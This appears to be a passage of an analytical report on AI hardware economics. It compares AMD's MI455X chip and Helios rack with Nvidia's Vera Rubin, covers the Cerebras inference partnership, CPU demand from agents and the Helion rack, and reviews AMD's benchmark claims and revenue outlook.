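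Caching also changes which stage of an agent's work takes the most chip time. For the 50-step agent described earlier, a perfect cache would cut prefill from a little over two minutes to 5 seconds on an MI455X running at 30% of its rated speed. If the agent also writes 27,000 tokens with an average context of 75,000, the chip could serve 27 such agents at once, and each agent's share of the decoding would take about 18 seconds of chip time. Decode would then take longer than prefill, so providers that cache well have more use for memory than for arithmetic.

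AMD nevertheless increased arithmetic speed more than memory bandwidth this generation. The MI455X has four times the peak 8-bit and 4-bit arithmetic speed of its predecessor, the MI355X, according to AMD's white paper on the design, but only 2.9 times the memory bandwidth. As a result, the number of users needed to balance the two rose from about 310 to 430.

In practice the imbalance is smaller, because chips get closer to their rated memory speed than to their rated arithmetic speed. ServeTheHome reported that AMD, at the Hot Chips conference, gave measured speeds of 20 terabytes a second in a decode test and 20 petaflops for 4-bit arithmetic. Those are 86% of the rated bandwidth and about half of the 40.3 petaflops on AMD's specification page. At the measured speeds, a 4-bit model would need about 250 simultaneous users to keep memory and arithmetic equally busy.

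### What training needs

Training is more like prefill. The chips have the full text in advance and process many tokens in parallel, so arithmetic speed is usually the limit. No user is waiting for an answer, so the developer can make batches as large as the training method allows.

A common training method keeps about 16 bytes in memory for each parameter, including the parameter itself, its latest correction and running averages of past corrections. A 100-billion-parameter model therefore needs 1.6 terabytes, which takes four MI455Xs to hold, plus the memory used to process text. For inference at 8 bits per parameter, the same model needs less than a quarter of one chip's memory.

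Large training runs also depend more than inference does on the network between racks, because thousands of chips each process different text and must combine their corrections to the model after every step. If one chip fails, the others may have to stop and return to the last saved copy of the model. A failure disrupts inference less, since a provider can run many separate copies of a model and send users to the ones that still work.

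In reinforcement learning, memory speed limits how quickly a model can generate practice attempts, and arithmetic speed limits how quickly it can learn from them. A developer that moves more of its training budget into reinforcement learning will therefore want chips with faster memory, whether or not AMD counts generating the attempts as inference.

### Helios

*AMD's Instinct MI455X* (Cozma, Nockert and Nintonito, 2026) calls the chip AMD's first GPU designed for rack-scale AI. Helios links 72 GPUs, on 18 trays of four, compared with 8 in AMD's earlier MI355X systems. Any GPU in Helios can reach any other through a single switch.

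The right-hand column below shows the lead AMD claims for Helios over Nvidia's newest rack, the Vera Rubin NVL72, which also has 72 GPUs. The claims come from AMD (2026) and its July slides. AMD compared the two companies' specifications and did not test the racks against each other.

| | One MI455X | Helios rack | Lead over Vera Rubin NVL72 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4-bit arithmetic | 40 petaflops | 2.9 exaflops | 15% |
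| 8-bit arithmetic | 20 petaflops | 1.4 exaflops | 15% |
| HBM capacity | 432 GB | 31 TB | 50% |
| HBM bandwidth | 23.3 TB/s | 1.7 PB/s | 6% |
| Links within the rack | 3.6 TB/s | 260 TB/s | none |
| Links between racks | 0.6 TB/s | 43 TB/s | 50% |

*AMD Helios Reaches Parity with Vera Rubin NVL72* (Burke, 2026) called this the first generation in which AMD matched Nvidia's flagship rack on specifications. AMD's biggest lead inside the rack is in memory capacity, which helps inference most. Its lead in memory speed, which usually limits decode, is small.

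A model may have to be served from several chips because it doesn't fit on one. At 8 bits, Kimi K2.6 takes up 1 terabyte and needs at least three MI455Xs. Using more chips can also make a model faster. If eight chips each hold an eighth of the dense model, they can read their parts at the same time, and one user could in theory get eight times as many tokens a second. In practice the gain is smaller because the chips have to exchange results at every layer.

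Sharing also saves memory. If each of the 72 chips held its own copy of the dense model, the copies would take up 7.2 of the rack's 31 terabytes. A single shared copy would free nearly all of those 7.2 terabytes for users' caches.

Mixture-of-experts models like Kimi K2.6 gain the most from a large rack. Each token uses only 32 billion parameters, but the tokens in a big batch go to different experts, so together the chips must load nearly the whole terabyte of parameters at each step. The batch must then be about 31 times as large as for a dense model, or roughly 13,400 users, before arithmetic takes as long as loading the parameters. With three chips, each would serve almost 4,500 users; with 72, each would serve about 190. If Kimi's cache is as compact as DeepSeek-R1's, the memory left over would hold about 600 tokens per user on three chips and about 64,000 on 72.

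For this to work, each token must travel to the chips that hold its experts and back at every layer. A chip in Helios can exchange data with the rest of its rack about a sixth as fast as it reads its own memory, and with other racks at about a sixth of that in-rack speed. Operators therefore have a strong reason to keep each copy of a model inside one rack.

With so many parts in one machine, something will often be broken. According to AMD's engineering blog, the rack has 12 switches on six trays, with several paths between any two GPUs. Losing one switch cuts bandwidth by about 8%, and losing a tray cuts it by about 17%. Operators can also divide a rack into isolated groups, so a faulty GPU interrupts only the work in its own group.

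### Which features are for inference?

Most of the design is equally useful for training, so AMD can sell these machines even if inference makes up less than 60% of demand. According to AMD's white paper, the extra low-precision arithmetic serves several purposes, including high inference throughput, large batches and faster training. The links within the rack carry tokens between experts in both training and inference. The links between racks matter most for training, and they are one of the two areas where AMD's lead over Nvidia is largest.

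Inference has shaped the chip's memory more than any other part of its design. Training can also use the 432 GB, but it can spread its data over more chips without making anyone wait. AMD's engineering blog mentions decode when it explains the larger on-chip caches and the hardware for moving data. The chip also has a new instruction that converts compressed 4-bit parameters into formats it can calculate with. This mainly helps inference, because developers usually compress a model after training it.

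In November 2026, AMD announced the MI450X, a version of the MI455X with only 288 GB of memory but the same arithmetic and memory speeds. Peddie (2026), in *AMD widens MI400 family for Helios*, expects it to cost less, though AMD has not published a price. By the same calculation as in the table of users above, an MI450X running the dense model could serve 38 users with 30,000 tokens each, against 67 on the MI455X. But it would have less cache to read at each step, so each user could get 81 tokens a second instead of 54, and total output would be only about 15% lower. The MI450X could therefore be good value for inference when the model and its caches fit in memory. The MI455X makes more sense for very long contexts.

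### Splitting the work with Cerebras

Cerebras, a California chip company, makes a processor the size of a whole silicon wafer, the disc from which other companies cut dozens of chips. It stores data in 44 GB of SRAM, a very fast memory built into the processor. According to AMD's slides, the processor's memory bandwidth is 21,000 terabytes a second, about 900 times that of the MI455X. But it has a tenth of the MI455X's memory capacity.

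In July, AMD and Cerebras announced a service that uses both companies' machines. Helios handles prefill and long contexts, and Cerebras handles decode, according to AMD (2026). This division suits the hardware because the fast memory on Cerebras's wafers brings little benefit in prefill, and a GPU is slow at decode when one user wants tokens as quickly as possible. eWeek reported that Cerebras is planning a similar service with Amazon, in which Amazon's Trainium chips do the prefill.

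After prefill, the KV cache has to move from one machine to the other. For the dense model and a 30,000-token prompt, the cache is about 5 GB and would take 0.05 seconds to send over one 800-gigabit link, the speed of AMD's newest network cards. For 200,000 tokens it is 33 GB, which would fill three-quarters of a wafer's memory. The parameters also have to fit on wafers. At 8 bits, the dense model takes three and Kimi K2.6 takes 23. The combination is therefore easiest to justify for users who will pay extra for speed and whose contexts are not too long.

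AMD and Cerebras expect their combined system to produce up to five times as many tokens per second per watt as Cerebras machines alone. They calculated this for Kimi K2.6. The figure does not measure the gain over Helios alone or over an Nvidia rack. The companies planned to offer the combined system as a service through Cerebras's cloud in the second half of 2026.

AMD's slides present this as one part of the inference market, with Helios on its own serving customers who want high throughput or a balance of throughput and speed. But in the fastest part, another company's processor handles the memory-limited stage. If many agents turn out to need very fast answers, AMD would mostly supply the arithmetic-limited stage.

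### AMD's projections

AMD made its main performance claims before many customers had the hardware. The endnotes to its slides show that most of the July figures came at least partly from calculations.

| AMD's claim | Model and conditions | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Up to 34 times the MI355X's throughput | DeepSeek V4 Flash, 4-bit, at three response speeds | Measurements and calculations, July |
| 10% to 15% more tokens per GPU than Vera Rubin | Kimi K2 Thinking, 32,000 tokens in and 8,000 out | AMD's model, compared with figures Nvidia had also modeled |
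| Up to 30% more tokens per dollar than Vera Rubin | The same | Estimates using projected hourly prices |
| Up to 5 times the tokens per watt with Cerebras | Kimi K2.6 | Modeling by both companies |
| Up to 30% more tokens per GPU than Vera Rubin | DeepSeek-R1, all requests available at the start | AMD's measurement, October |

The 34-fold gain is the highest of three results. AMD compared the chips at low, medium and high interactivity (the number of tokens per second each user receives) and got gains of 4, 15 and 34 times. AMD's launch announcement (AMD, 2026) leaves out "up to" and says the MI455X delivers 34 times the throughput.

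A fourfold gain would fit the specifications, since the new chip has four times the arithmetic throughput and 2.9 times the memory bandwidth. The much larger gains probably come from high interactivity, where each user must receive output quickly. An older system that can barely reach the required speed serves very few users at once, so a machine that reaches it easily can look dozens of times better. Spreading a model over more chips helps most there. A buyer with less urgent work can expect a gain closer to fourfold.

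The comparison with Vera Rubin is weaker evidence, because AMD compared its own model of Helios with Nvidia's model of its rack. The claim of 30% more tokens per dollar also relies on a price forecast. If Helios produces 10% to 15% more tokens, it would have to cost about 12% to 15% less per hour to reach 30%. That will depend on what cloud companies charge, and rental prices rose sharply in the autumn.

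### Measurements and outside tests

In November, AMD published its first measured comparison with Vera Rubin. In AMD's laboratory, the MI455X produced 21,333 tokens a second per GPU on DeepSeek-R1, up to 30% more than a result Nvidia had published in September. AMD followed the rules of MLPerf Inference, a set of tests run by the industry association MLCommons, but did not submit the result for outside review. Peddie advises buyers to compare the number formats, systems and software behind the two results before relying on the difference.

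According to ServerNews' *AMD представила ускорители Instinct MI450X с уменьшенным объёмом памяти* (2026), AMD gave two hardware reasons for the lead: 20% more memory bandwidth and faster links within the rack. In July, AMD had claimed only 6% more bandwidth and equally fast links. The Vera Rubin system in Nvidia's test therefore seems to have been slower than the specifications AMD used in July. If Nvidia later sells or tests a faster version, AMD's lead will shrink.

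The test also used MLPerf's offline scenario, which is easier than its server scenario. Offline, the system gets all the requests at the start and can arrange them into ideal batches. In the server scenario, requests arrive over time and the system must answer each one promptly. In an earlier round, the same 288 Nvidia GPUs produced 2.49 million tokens a second offline but only 1.56 million in the server scenario, according to StorageReview. A similar drop would bring the MI455X down to about 13,300 tokens a second.

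AMD's result also helps estimate how many chips the world's inference needs. DeepSeek-R1 uses 37 billion parameters for each token, so writing 21,333 tokens a second takes about 1.6 petaflops, or 8% of the MI455X's 8-bit rating. On the earlier assumptions, inference would make up 60% of the world's AI computing if chips ran it at about 9% utilization. So even under ideal conditions, decode runs at roughly the low utilization that Su's figure would require. But most of the world's tokens are input, which chips process much more efficiently, so average utilization may be well above 8%.

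AMD and Nvidia both submitted results to MLPerf's September round, though AMD entered the older MI355X. A cluster of 512 MI355Xs had the highest total output on DeepSeek-R1 in both scenarios, according to HardverFokusz.hu's *MLPerf Inference v6.1* (2026). That cluster had 78% more chips than Nvidia's largest systems, which had 288 GPUs, so its lead doesn't show that each chip was faster. AMD also beat Nvidia's GB200 on Llama 2 70B, an old dense model. Nvidia's GB300 led on GPT-OSS 120B among systems with 8 and 72 GPUs, and 72 Vera Rubin GPUs were 95% faster than the GB300.

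Software can change these rankings quickly. Nvidia improved its results by up to 1.6 times between two rounds through software alone. AMD (2026) used data from InferenceX, another open benchmark, run by SemiAnalysis, to show that the MI355X became more than 100 times as fast on DeepSeek V4 Pro in less than a month. The chip was the same, so the first version of the software must have used it very badly. AMD's own tests on eight MI355Xs show smaller gains from a later software release, averaging 3.3 times for inference and 2.4 times for training. In the SemiAnalysis article *Can AMD break the CUDA Moat?*, Shan, Nishball and Xie (2026) reported in July that AMD's software had improved but that its internal development clusters were unstable.

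The benchmark closest to the work Su was talking about is MLPerf Endpoints, which MLCommons introduced in November. It uses long coding and office tasks, and also checks that faster serving hasn't made the model's answers worse. NVIDIA reported that 32 Vera Rubin GPUs running the model Kimi K3 handled 1,024 requests at once, with each user receiving about 50 tokens a second. That is 32 requests per GPU, far below the hundreds needed to keep a chip's arithmetic units busy. Total output was about 1,300 tokens a second per GPU, while AMD's comparison implies roughly 16,400 for Vera Rubin running DeepSeek-R1 offline. The models differ, but a gap this large suggests that offline results are a poor guide when planning for agents.

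NVIDIA also reported that Vera Rubin produced more than ten times as many tokens per kilowatt as its previous rack, the GB300, at that response speed. The GB300 handled only 48 requests on 48 GPUs, so it was already performing poorly at the speed NVIDIA chose for the comparison. MLCommons had verified the GB300 result but not yet the Vera Rubin one.

Training improved less. In *NVIDIA Sweeps MLPerf Training and Endpoints as Vera Rubin Debuts*, Koparkar (2026) reports a gain of up to twofold for Vera Rubin in MLPerf's training tests. The two gains are measured differently, but the gap between them is wide enough to suggest that buyers who serve agents have more reason to replace their racks than buyers who mainly train models.

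## Why do agents need more CPUs, and what is the Helion rack for?

Suppose a developer asks an agent to fix a calendar app that shows some meetings on the wrong day. The agent's model runs on an accelerator, but nearly everything else the agent does runs on a CPU.

| Step | Chip |
|---|---|
| Start a sandbox with a copy of the app's code | CPU |
| Read the bug report and decide where to look | Accelerator |
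| Search the code for date calculations | CPU |
| Read the results and ask for examples of affected meetings | Accelerator |
| Find the meetings in a test database | CPU |
| Write a correction | Accelerator |
| Save the correction and run the app's tests | CPU |
| Read the failures and try again | Accelerator |

A sandbox is an isolated environment with its own files, where an agent can run code without affecting anyone else's work. Some agents can share a sandbox. *Not All AI Agents Are Equal* (2026) describes question-answering and web-search agents that send many users' requests to the same set of tools. Coding agents usually need their own sandboxes because they change files and run programs that nobody has checked.

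### Where the time goes

*AgentCgroup* (Zheng, Yang and colleagues, 2026) timed 144 runs of the coding agent Claude Code on real software problems. Running the model took 40% to 45% of the total time. Starting the sandbox and the agent took 31% to 48%, and using tools took 13% to 24%.

*Towards Understanding, Analyzing, and Optimizing Agentic AI Execution* (Raj, Kundu and colleagues, 2025) measured five kinds of agent on two machines, one with a workstation GPU and one with Nvidia's faster H200. The balance between CPU and GPU depended heavily on the task.

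| Task | GPU | Time spent outside the model | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixing real software problems | Various | 55–60% | Zheng and colleagues |
| Short programming problems | Workstation | 25–38% | Raj and colleagues |
| Short programming problems | H200 | up to 65% | Raj and colleagues |
| Answering questions from 115 GB of documents | H200 | up to 89% | Raj and colleagues |
| Math problems with an online calculator | H200 | about 23% | Raj and colleagues |

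The second study has five authors, two of whom work at Intel, which sells server CPUs. The two machines also had different CPUs, so the faster GPU may not explain the whole rise for programming problems, but it must explain some of it. If the model takes 42% of a task's time and a new accelerator runs it ten times as fast, the whole task runs only about 1.6 times as fast, and the CPU's work takes 93% of the new total time. Customers who pay extra for very fast inference therefore have the most to gain from faster CPUs.

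Better software can remove some of the CPU's work. Most of the start-up time that Zheng and colleagues measured came from how their container program prepared each sandbox's files. *Readie* (2026) presents a faster sandbox and tests it by replaying code that agents had written for 1,084 data-analysis tasks. Start-up time fell from 1.23 hours to 0.14, and total time fell from 4.40 hours to 3.35.

Energy use is harder to interpret. *Where Does the Energy Go?* (Luo, Li and colleagues, 2026) measured the power used by a server with two GPUs and two CPUs as it ran 50 bug-fixing tasks one after another. The GPUs used 56% of the power and the CPUs 24%. But the CPUs drew about as much power during this work (333 watts) as when the same server was only answering chat messages (about 340 watts), so their share reflects the server more than the agents' use of tools.

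Raj and colleagues counted only the energy that chips used above their idle level. For the coding agent, the CPU used 10% to 16% of that energy with up to eight tasks at once, and 33% with 128 tasks.

The GPUs in Luo and colleagues' test drew about 800 watts while running the model and about 150 watts while the agent used its tools. They were nearly idle during tool use because they served only one agent. A cloud provider would use that time to run other agents' requests, so a task that spends half its time on CPUs doesn't have to leave an accelerator idle for half the time.

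### How many CPUs do agents need?

A single agent needs very little CPU capacity. In Zheng and colleagues' study, agents based on Claude Haiku 4.5 used an average of 13% of one core (a CPU has many cores, each of which can run a program by itself). *Rethinking AI Cloud Infrastructure for Agentic Serving Systems* (2026) reports a similar pattern in more than 100 sandboxes on a commercial platform, which were mostly idle, with sharp peaks when agents called tools.

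More cores don't necessarily help one agent either. *CPU Micro-Architectural Characteristic Sensitivity Study on CPU-Side Agentic Task Latency* (Adiletta, Ji and colleagues, 2026) measured 39 replayed command-line tasks on an Intel desktop chip. Going from one core to four made a single agent's CPU work only 3% to 5% faster. Raising the clock speed from 2.5 to 5.5 gigahertz made it 15% faster, or 34% faster with eight agents running at once. Core count can matter more for other work. The paper cites an experiment by Choi and colleagues in which going from two cores to eight cut the delay in a question-answering task 13-fold.

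Most of the demand for CPUs therefore comes from running many agents at once. In the NVIDIA benchmark described earlier, each GPU handled 32 agent requests at a time. At that rate, the 72 GPUs in a Helios rack would handle about 2,300. If agents spend 45% of their time running the model, keeping that many requests active takes about 5,100 agents. Giving each agent its own core would take 20 of AMD's 256-core CPUs. If the agents could share cores perfectly, three CPUs would be enough.

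Helios already has about 4,600 CPU cores, or one 256-core chip for every four GPUs, but those CPUs have to keep the GPUs supplied with work. Adding 20 more CPUs for sandboxes would bring the ratio to about two GPUs per CPU. This fits what Lian Jye Su, an analyst at the research firm Omdia, told Network World: the industry expects the ratio of accelerators to CPUs to fall from 16:1 to 4:1 and eventually 1:1 (Thomas, 2026, *AMD unveils Helion as agentic AI fuels demand for data center CPUs*).

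Some operators already have far more CPUs than that. *SwarmX* (2026) describes an agent cluster with several million CPU cores and nearly 1,000 GPUs, or thousands of cores per GPU. The cluster's GPUs may do only part of the agents' inference, so the ratio could be misleading.

Agents' tools can also need accelerators. *Towards Efficient HPC Systems for Agents* (2026) compared coding agents with human users on FASRC, a research cluster, and found that the agents used 29% of CPU core-hours and 43% of GPU-hours. An agent that starts a large simulation or trains a small model creates demand for both CPUs and accelerators.

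### AMD's three classes of server

AMD divides the servers that agents need into three classes. General-purpose servers run websites, databases and business software, and would hold the calendar app's database. Agent servers run the sandboxes, and AMD wants them to have as many capable cores per watt as possible.

The third class is the host node, a server whose CPU feeds work to GPUs in the same machine. The CPU turns text into tokens, schedules requests and tells the GPUs which calculations to start. If it is slow, expensive GPUs sit idle. Adiletta and colleagues cite a test in which turning text into tokens took up to 49% of the time before a model's first output, because most of the prompt was already cached. *Characterizing CPU-Induced Slowdowns in Multi-GPU LLM Inference* (2026) studies this kind of delay on Intel CPUs and Nvidia GPUs, and warns that the results may differ on AMD's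 many-core chips.

AMD's newest server CPUs, the sixth generation of EPYC, are code-named "Venice." The largest has 256 Zen 6 cores and can run 512 threads, because each core can work on two streams of instructions at once. AMD recommends this version for sandboxes and a version with clock speeds of up to 5 gigahertz for host nodes. It plans a separate design for each of these uses in 2028.

### A market outside the 60%

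AMD's forecast for the 2030 server CPU market rose quickly during 2026. In June it was over $120 billion. In July, AMD's slides showed the market growing from about $26 billion in 2025 to about $220 billion in 2030. In October, according to 凤凰网, Su said the market would pass $200 billion, growing about 50% a year, and that AMD had raised its forecast three times in nine months.

October's figure probably isn't a reduction from July's. Fierce Network also reported July's forecast as more than $200 billion, and growth of 50% a year from $26 billion gives $197 billion in 2030. The increase between June and July was much larger, with implied growth rising from about 36% a year to about 53%. AMD may have learned a lot from its customers in those few weeks, or it may still have been repeating an older forecast in June.

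AMD forecasts the CPU market separately from the accelerator market of nearly $1.5 trillion. Su's 60% estimate for inference covers only the accelerator market, so CPUs that companies buy to run agents don't count toward it.

Even in the higher forecast, server CPU spending rises only from about 13% of accelerator spending in 2025, on AMD's July figures, to about 16% in 2030. But that spending includes CPUs for ordinary servers, which probably made up most of the CPU market in 2025. If spending on those doubled to about $50 billion by 2030, CPUs for host nodes and agent servers would account for roughly $170 billion, or three-quarters of the market. AMD's chart doesn't give amounts for the three classes.

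### Helion

Helion, which AMD announced on the day of Su's October keynote, is a rack design that other companies can build and adapt. AMD plans to give the specification to the Open Compute Project. *AMD Helion brings agentic AI compute at rack scale* (Gibson, 2026) describes two examples. One is for the largest cloud companies and has only CPUs, with up to 32,768 cores, which would connect to accelerators elsewhere. The other combines CPUs, GPUs and general-purpose servers for businesses that want to run agents on their own premises.

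| | Helios | Helion |
|---|---|---|
| Main job | Training and running models | Running agents and their tools |
| CPU cores | about 4,600 | up to 32,768 |
| GPUs | 72 MI455Xs, linked as one machine | None, or a small number of MI350Ps |
| Cooling | Liquid | Air or liquid |
| Likely buyers | AI developers and large cloud companies | Large cloud companies and other businesses |

Helion and Helios racks can work together, according to *AMD Unveils Helion Racks With 32,768 Zen 6 EPYC Cores* (Killian, 2026). On the estimate above, with one core per agent, a full CPU-only Helion could run the sandboxes for about six Helios racks.

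Reports disagree on how many GPUs Helion can hold. 凤凰网 says up to 32 MI350Ps, but Thomas says 16, as does *AMD is preparing a massive overhaul of the data center rack* (Udinmwen, 2026). Udinmwen also puts the rack's performance at 74 petaflops, which is between 3% and 5% of Helios's, depending on the number format.

The MI350P is a card that fits in an ordinary air-cooled server. It has 144 GB of memory and draws 450 to 600 watts. AMD says one card can run a model with up to 260 billion parameters at 4 bits each, although the parameters would take up 130 GB and leave little room for users' caches. AMD also claims the card produces up to 4.2 times as many tokens per dollar as Nvidia's RTX Pro 6000. That figure is the best result from tests with different numbers of simultaneous users, and it relies on AMD's estimate of what a server with its cards will cost.

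The all-in-one rack suits a bank or a hospital that wants to keep its data in-house and mostly needs small or medium-sized models. Helion's token router can send harder requests to a more capable model in the cloud. A company that wants to train large models, or serve them to millions of people, would still need something like Helios.

AMD says Helion lets customers use IT infrastructure they already have. But its 21-inch rack is wider and taller than a standard one, according to Tom's Hardware's *AMD debuts Helion reference design for agentic AI servers*. Power could be a bigger obstacle. Udinmwen pointed out that AMD's presentation gave no figures for power or cooling. The CPU-only version needs 128 of the 256-core chips. If they are EPYC 9996s, which AMD rates at 600 watts each, the CPUs alone would draw about 77 kilowatts. Air-cooled versions will probably have to hold fewer CPUs.

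Helion adds a shared design that several suppliers can build and that has room for GPUs. Core count isn't its main advantage, because in July AMD showed racks from other manufacturers with 43,008 and 49,152 Venice cores.

Analysts told Thomas that putting agents and accelerators in separate racks could make better use of the accelerators, but that the extra network traffic might reduce the savings. The text of an average coding task, at 4.17 million tokens, comes to only about 17 megabytes. The files needed to start a sandbox are much larger, averaging 3.5 gigabytes in Zheng and colleagues' study, so an operator would want to keep copies of them near the CPUs.

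AMD expected its partners to have Helion racks available in November 2026, though Tom's Hardware's headline said the design would ship in 2027.

### Agents per watt

AMD claims that Venice can run up to 2.1 times as many agents per watt as Intel's newest chips, and up to 2.8 times as many as CPUs based on designs from the British company Arm. According to an endnote, AMD calculated these figures without running any agents. It used each chip's thread count as a stand-in for the number of agents and divided that by the chip's rated power.

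| CPU | Cores | Threads | Watts | Threads per watt | Cores per watt |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AMD EPYC 9956 (Venice) | 256 | 512 | 400 | 1.28 | 0.64 |
| AMD EPYC 9965 (previous generation) | 192 | 384 | 500 | 0.77 | 0.38 |
| Intel Xeon 6980P | 128 | 256 | 500 | 0.51 | 0.26 |
| Arm AGI | 136 | 136 | 300 | 0.45 | 0.45 |
| Nvidia Vera | 88 | 176 | 450 | 0.39 | 0.20 |

Two threads on one core share its circuits, so they do much less work than two cores would. Arm's chip runs one thread per core, which gives each agent a core to itself. If we count cores instead of threads, AMD's lead over Arm falls from 2.8 times to 1.4 times.

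AMD's own estimates narrow the gap further, putting the EPYC 9996 only 26% ahead of Arm's chip in performance per watt on the 2017 version of SPEC, a standard CPU test. AMD also used its own compiler (software that prepares programs to run on a chip) for the EPYC and a general one for Arm, which may have helped the EPYC.

Nvidia's case for Vera is that it has fewer but faster cores. By AMD's estimates, each Vera core is about 30% faster than a core in the 256-core EPYC on the 2026 version of SPEC, with the same compiler for both. Vera also has about twice the memory bandwidth per core. This could help when a developer is waiting for an agent to finish its tests, though the small gains from higher clock speeds in Adiletta and colleagues' experiment suggest it won't help every task much. The EPYC still does about 1.7 times as much work per watt as Vera on SPEC, compared with the 3.3-times lead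 implied by AMD's thread count. AMD also estimates that the high-frequency 96-core EPYC is 1.2 times as fast per core as Vera.

Memory may limit the number of agents before cores do. An agent in Zheng and colleagues' study could briefly need 2 to 4 gigabytes, so their 128-gigabyte machine had room for only 32 to 64 agents at peak use. The machine's CPU would still have been less than 36% busy. Running 512 agents on one EPYC chip would take 1 to 2 terabytes if they all peaked together. An operator who expects the peaks to be spread out could install less memory, but an agent that runs out may crash and lose its work.

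## Does growth in inference favour AMD over its competitors?

AMD reported record results on November 3, 2026, three weeks after Su's keynote. Its data center division took in $8.5 billion in the third quarter, up 97% from a year earlier, out of total revenue of $13.4 billion, according to *AMD earnings* (Dina, 2026). AMD expects about $17 billion in the fourth quarter, which would put it ahead of Intel for the first time. On the earnings call, Su said inference and agents would help data center growth speed up again. Her prepared remarks, abridged and translated into Chinese in Eastmoney's *AI算力爆发！AMD财报会* (2026), contain no new figure for inference's share.

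AMD doesn't publish its accelerator revenue separately, but we can work out an upper limit from the call. According to Eastmoney, AMD expects accelerators to overtake server CPUs in the fourth quarter, so in the third quarter they must have brought in less than half of the division's revenue, or under $4.3 billion. That is less than $17 billion a year. If the accelerator market is worth about $300 billion in 2026, as steady growth toward AMD's forecast would imply, AMD has less than 6% of it.

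So far, agents seem to have helped AMD's CPUs, which Su's 60% doesn't cover, more than its accelerators. Su said that server sales to cloud companies and to other businesses had both more than doubled, as Kovar (2026) reported in *AMD Data Center Revenue Soars 97 Percent On AI, EPYC Demand*. Since the whole data center division grew 97%, the rest of it, mostly accelerators, must have grown by less.

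The fourth quarter may be different. If revenue from AMD's other divisions stays at its third-quarter level, the data center division will take in about $12 billion, more than $6 billion of it from accelerators. Accelerator revenue would then be up at least 40% from the third quarter, mostly because of Helios.

### The first Helios customers

In August, S&P Global (2026) listed Helios as due to ship in the third quarter, and AMD met that schedule. Su said Anthropic, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI and Oracle were running their latest models on their first racks. She expected deployments to rise substantially in the fourth quarter, when HPE, Dell, Lenovo and Supermicro also start shipping systems (Kovar).

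AMD named the customers but did not give the number of racks. According to Dina, Meta said in October that its racks were running. In a Korean report on the results, 박 (2026) cites Reuters as saying that Meta is testing its first systems. Both can be true, but a rack under test is a much smaller deployment than the 6 gigawatts that Meta may eventually take.

OpenAI's agreement, which is the same size, starts in the second half of 2026, according to AllMind (2025). AMD's guidance for 2027 provides a rough way to convert these contracts from gigawatts into dollars.

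AMD's 2026 revenue should be about $52 billion, assuming roughly $10 billion in the first quarter. AMD expects revenue to grow more than 80% in 2027, to about $94 billion, and expects at least 80% of that, or $75 billion, to come from data centers. Server CPUs will probably bring in around $17 billion in 2026, and AMD expects that to double in 2027. This leaves about $40 billion for accelerators in 2027. An analyst on the call put planned deployments of AMD hardware that year at roughly 3 gigawatts (Kovar), so each gigawatt would bring AMD a little over $13 billion.

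At that price, the OpenAI and Meta contracts would each be worth up to $80 billion over several years, and Anthropic's 2 gigawatts up to $27 billion. Accelerator revenue of $40 billion would give AMD about 9% of the 2027 market, if the market grows 50% to $450 billion. The estimate could easily be off by a quarter, because AMD may record revenue for some racks in a different year than customers switch them on.

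### What AMD gives its customers

In its October 2025 agreement, AMD gave OpenAI a warrant to buy up to 160 million AMD shares for a cent each. OpenAI earns the shares in stages, as it deploys AMD's hardware and as AMD's share price reaches set levels. This works like a discount that AMD's shareholders pay for. For example, a customer that buys $10 billion of racks and receives $1 billion of shares has paid a net $9 billion.

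Changes in the value of customers' warrants had a large effect on AMD's official third-quarter profit, according to Eastmoney. These changes don't affect its cash flow or the adjusted profit it emphasizes to investors. The shares that customers can get through the warrants matter when comparing AMD's prices with Nvidia's.

AMD also invests in its customers. It has committed $5 billion to Anthropic and put $1 billion into Meta (Wheatley, 2026, *AMD beats expectations as agentic AI sparks its data center revenue growth*). On the estimate above, the $5 billion is nearly a fifth of what Anthropic would pay for its full 2 gigawatts. Anthropic gives up shares in return, so the investment isn't simply a rebate, but AMD is helping to finance demand for its own chips. This makes the size of these contracts weaker evidence that customers prefer AMD's hardware.

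### Will the buyers use it for inference?

AMD made its clearest statement on this in its first-quarter call, when it said customers were moving from pilots to large-scale production, "particularly in inference," and credited its chips' memory capacity and bandwidth (AMD, 2026). The call took place before Helios shipped, so the statement describes the older Instinct chips.

By November, Su was saying that customers had expanded their use of Instinct for both inference and training. She didn't say how the five Helios customers planned to split their use between the two. "Latest models and workloads" could mean either, and a company like Anthropic can switch the same racks between them. Inference probably accounts for most of AMD's installed accelerators, and Helios will probably bring in more training because AMD designed its networking partly for training.

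### Why inference is easier to win

Most AI developers learned to program GPUs with CUDA, Nvidia's software platform. Over nearly two decades, Nvidia and its customers have written a large amount of CUDA code, which doesn't run directly on AMD's chips. AMD's alternative is ROCm.

A company that only serves models needs much less of this software. It has to run the model forward, manage the KV cache and schedule requests. Training also needs code that updates the parameters and keeps thousands of chips synchronized for weeks. Small numerical errors that would hardly change one answer can ruin a long training run. Users of an AI service also can't tell whose chips produced an answer, so the provider is free to switch chips.

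A company serving a model can also save more by switching chips than a researcher can. Suppose a provider spends $1 billion a year on serving one model, and another company's chips would do it 10% more cheaply. The provider could save $100 million a year, enough to pay 200 engineers $500,000 each to move the code. A researcher whose experiment uses $50,000 of computing would save only $5,000, about half a week's pay for one of those engineers. Researchers also change their code constantly, so they would have to keep moving it.

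Buyers who serve models at this scale can compare suppliers by cost per token. According to GamesBeat's *AMD CEO says data center revenue more than doubled year-over-year*, Su told analysts in August that large, fast memory lowers a system's total cost, but that the benefit depends on the workload. The comparison between the MI455X and the MI450X, which has less memory, supports both points.

AI tools are reducing the work needed to move code to AMD's chips. In November, Su said an Anthropic engineer had used Claude to get Anthropic's newest model running on a rack of MI355Xs in one weekend, with strong performance (Eastmoney). AMD has also added a tool to ROCm that finds and fixes slow code, which it says can cut weeks of engineering to hours.

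The weekend's work is impressive evidence that CUDA matters less than it used to. But it involved two companies with a large contract between them, one of which sells the AI that did the work. Su gave no figure for speed or cost per token, and serving a model reliably to millions of people takes more than getting it to run well. The engineer was probably preparing the model to answer users, in which case the work is weak evidence about training.

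The bigger problem for AMD is that Claude can help move code to other chips as well. If software stops tying customers to Nvidia, AMD will have to share the benefit with other chipmakers, such as Google and Amazon. A customer that took a weekend to adopt AMD's hardware could also leave just as quickly.

Jacob Bourne, an analyst whom SiliconANGLE (2026) quoted after AMD's second-quarter results, said that Nvidia's CUDA advantage "remains formidable." But he thought that AMD's Helios, big customers and continued spending on ROCm were turning the company from a chip challenger into an AI infrastructure competitor. SemiAnalysis's July account of unstable development clusters suggests that AMD still has work to do, particularly for customers who want to train models on its machines.

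### Custom chips suit the same work

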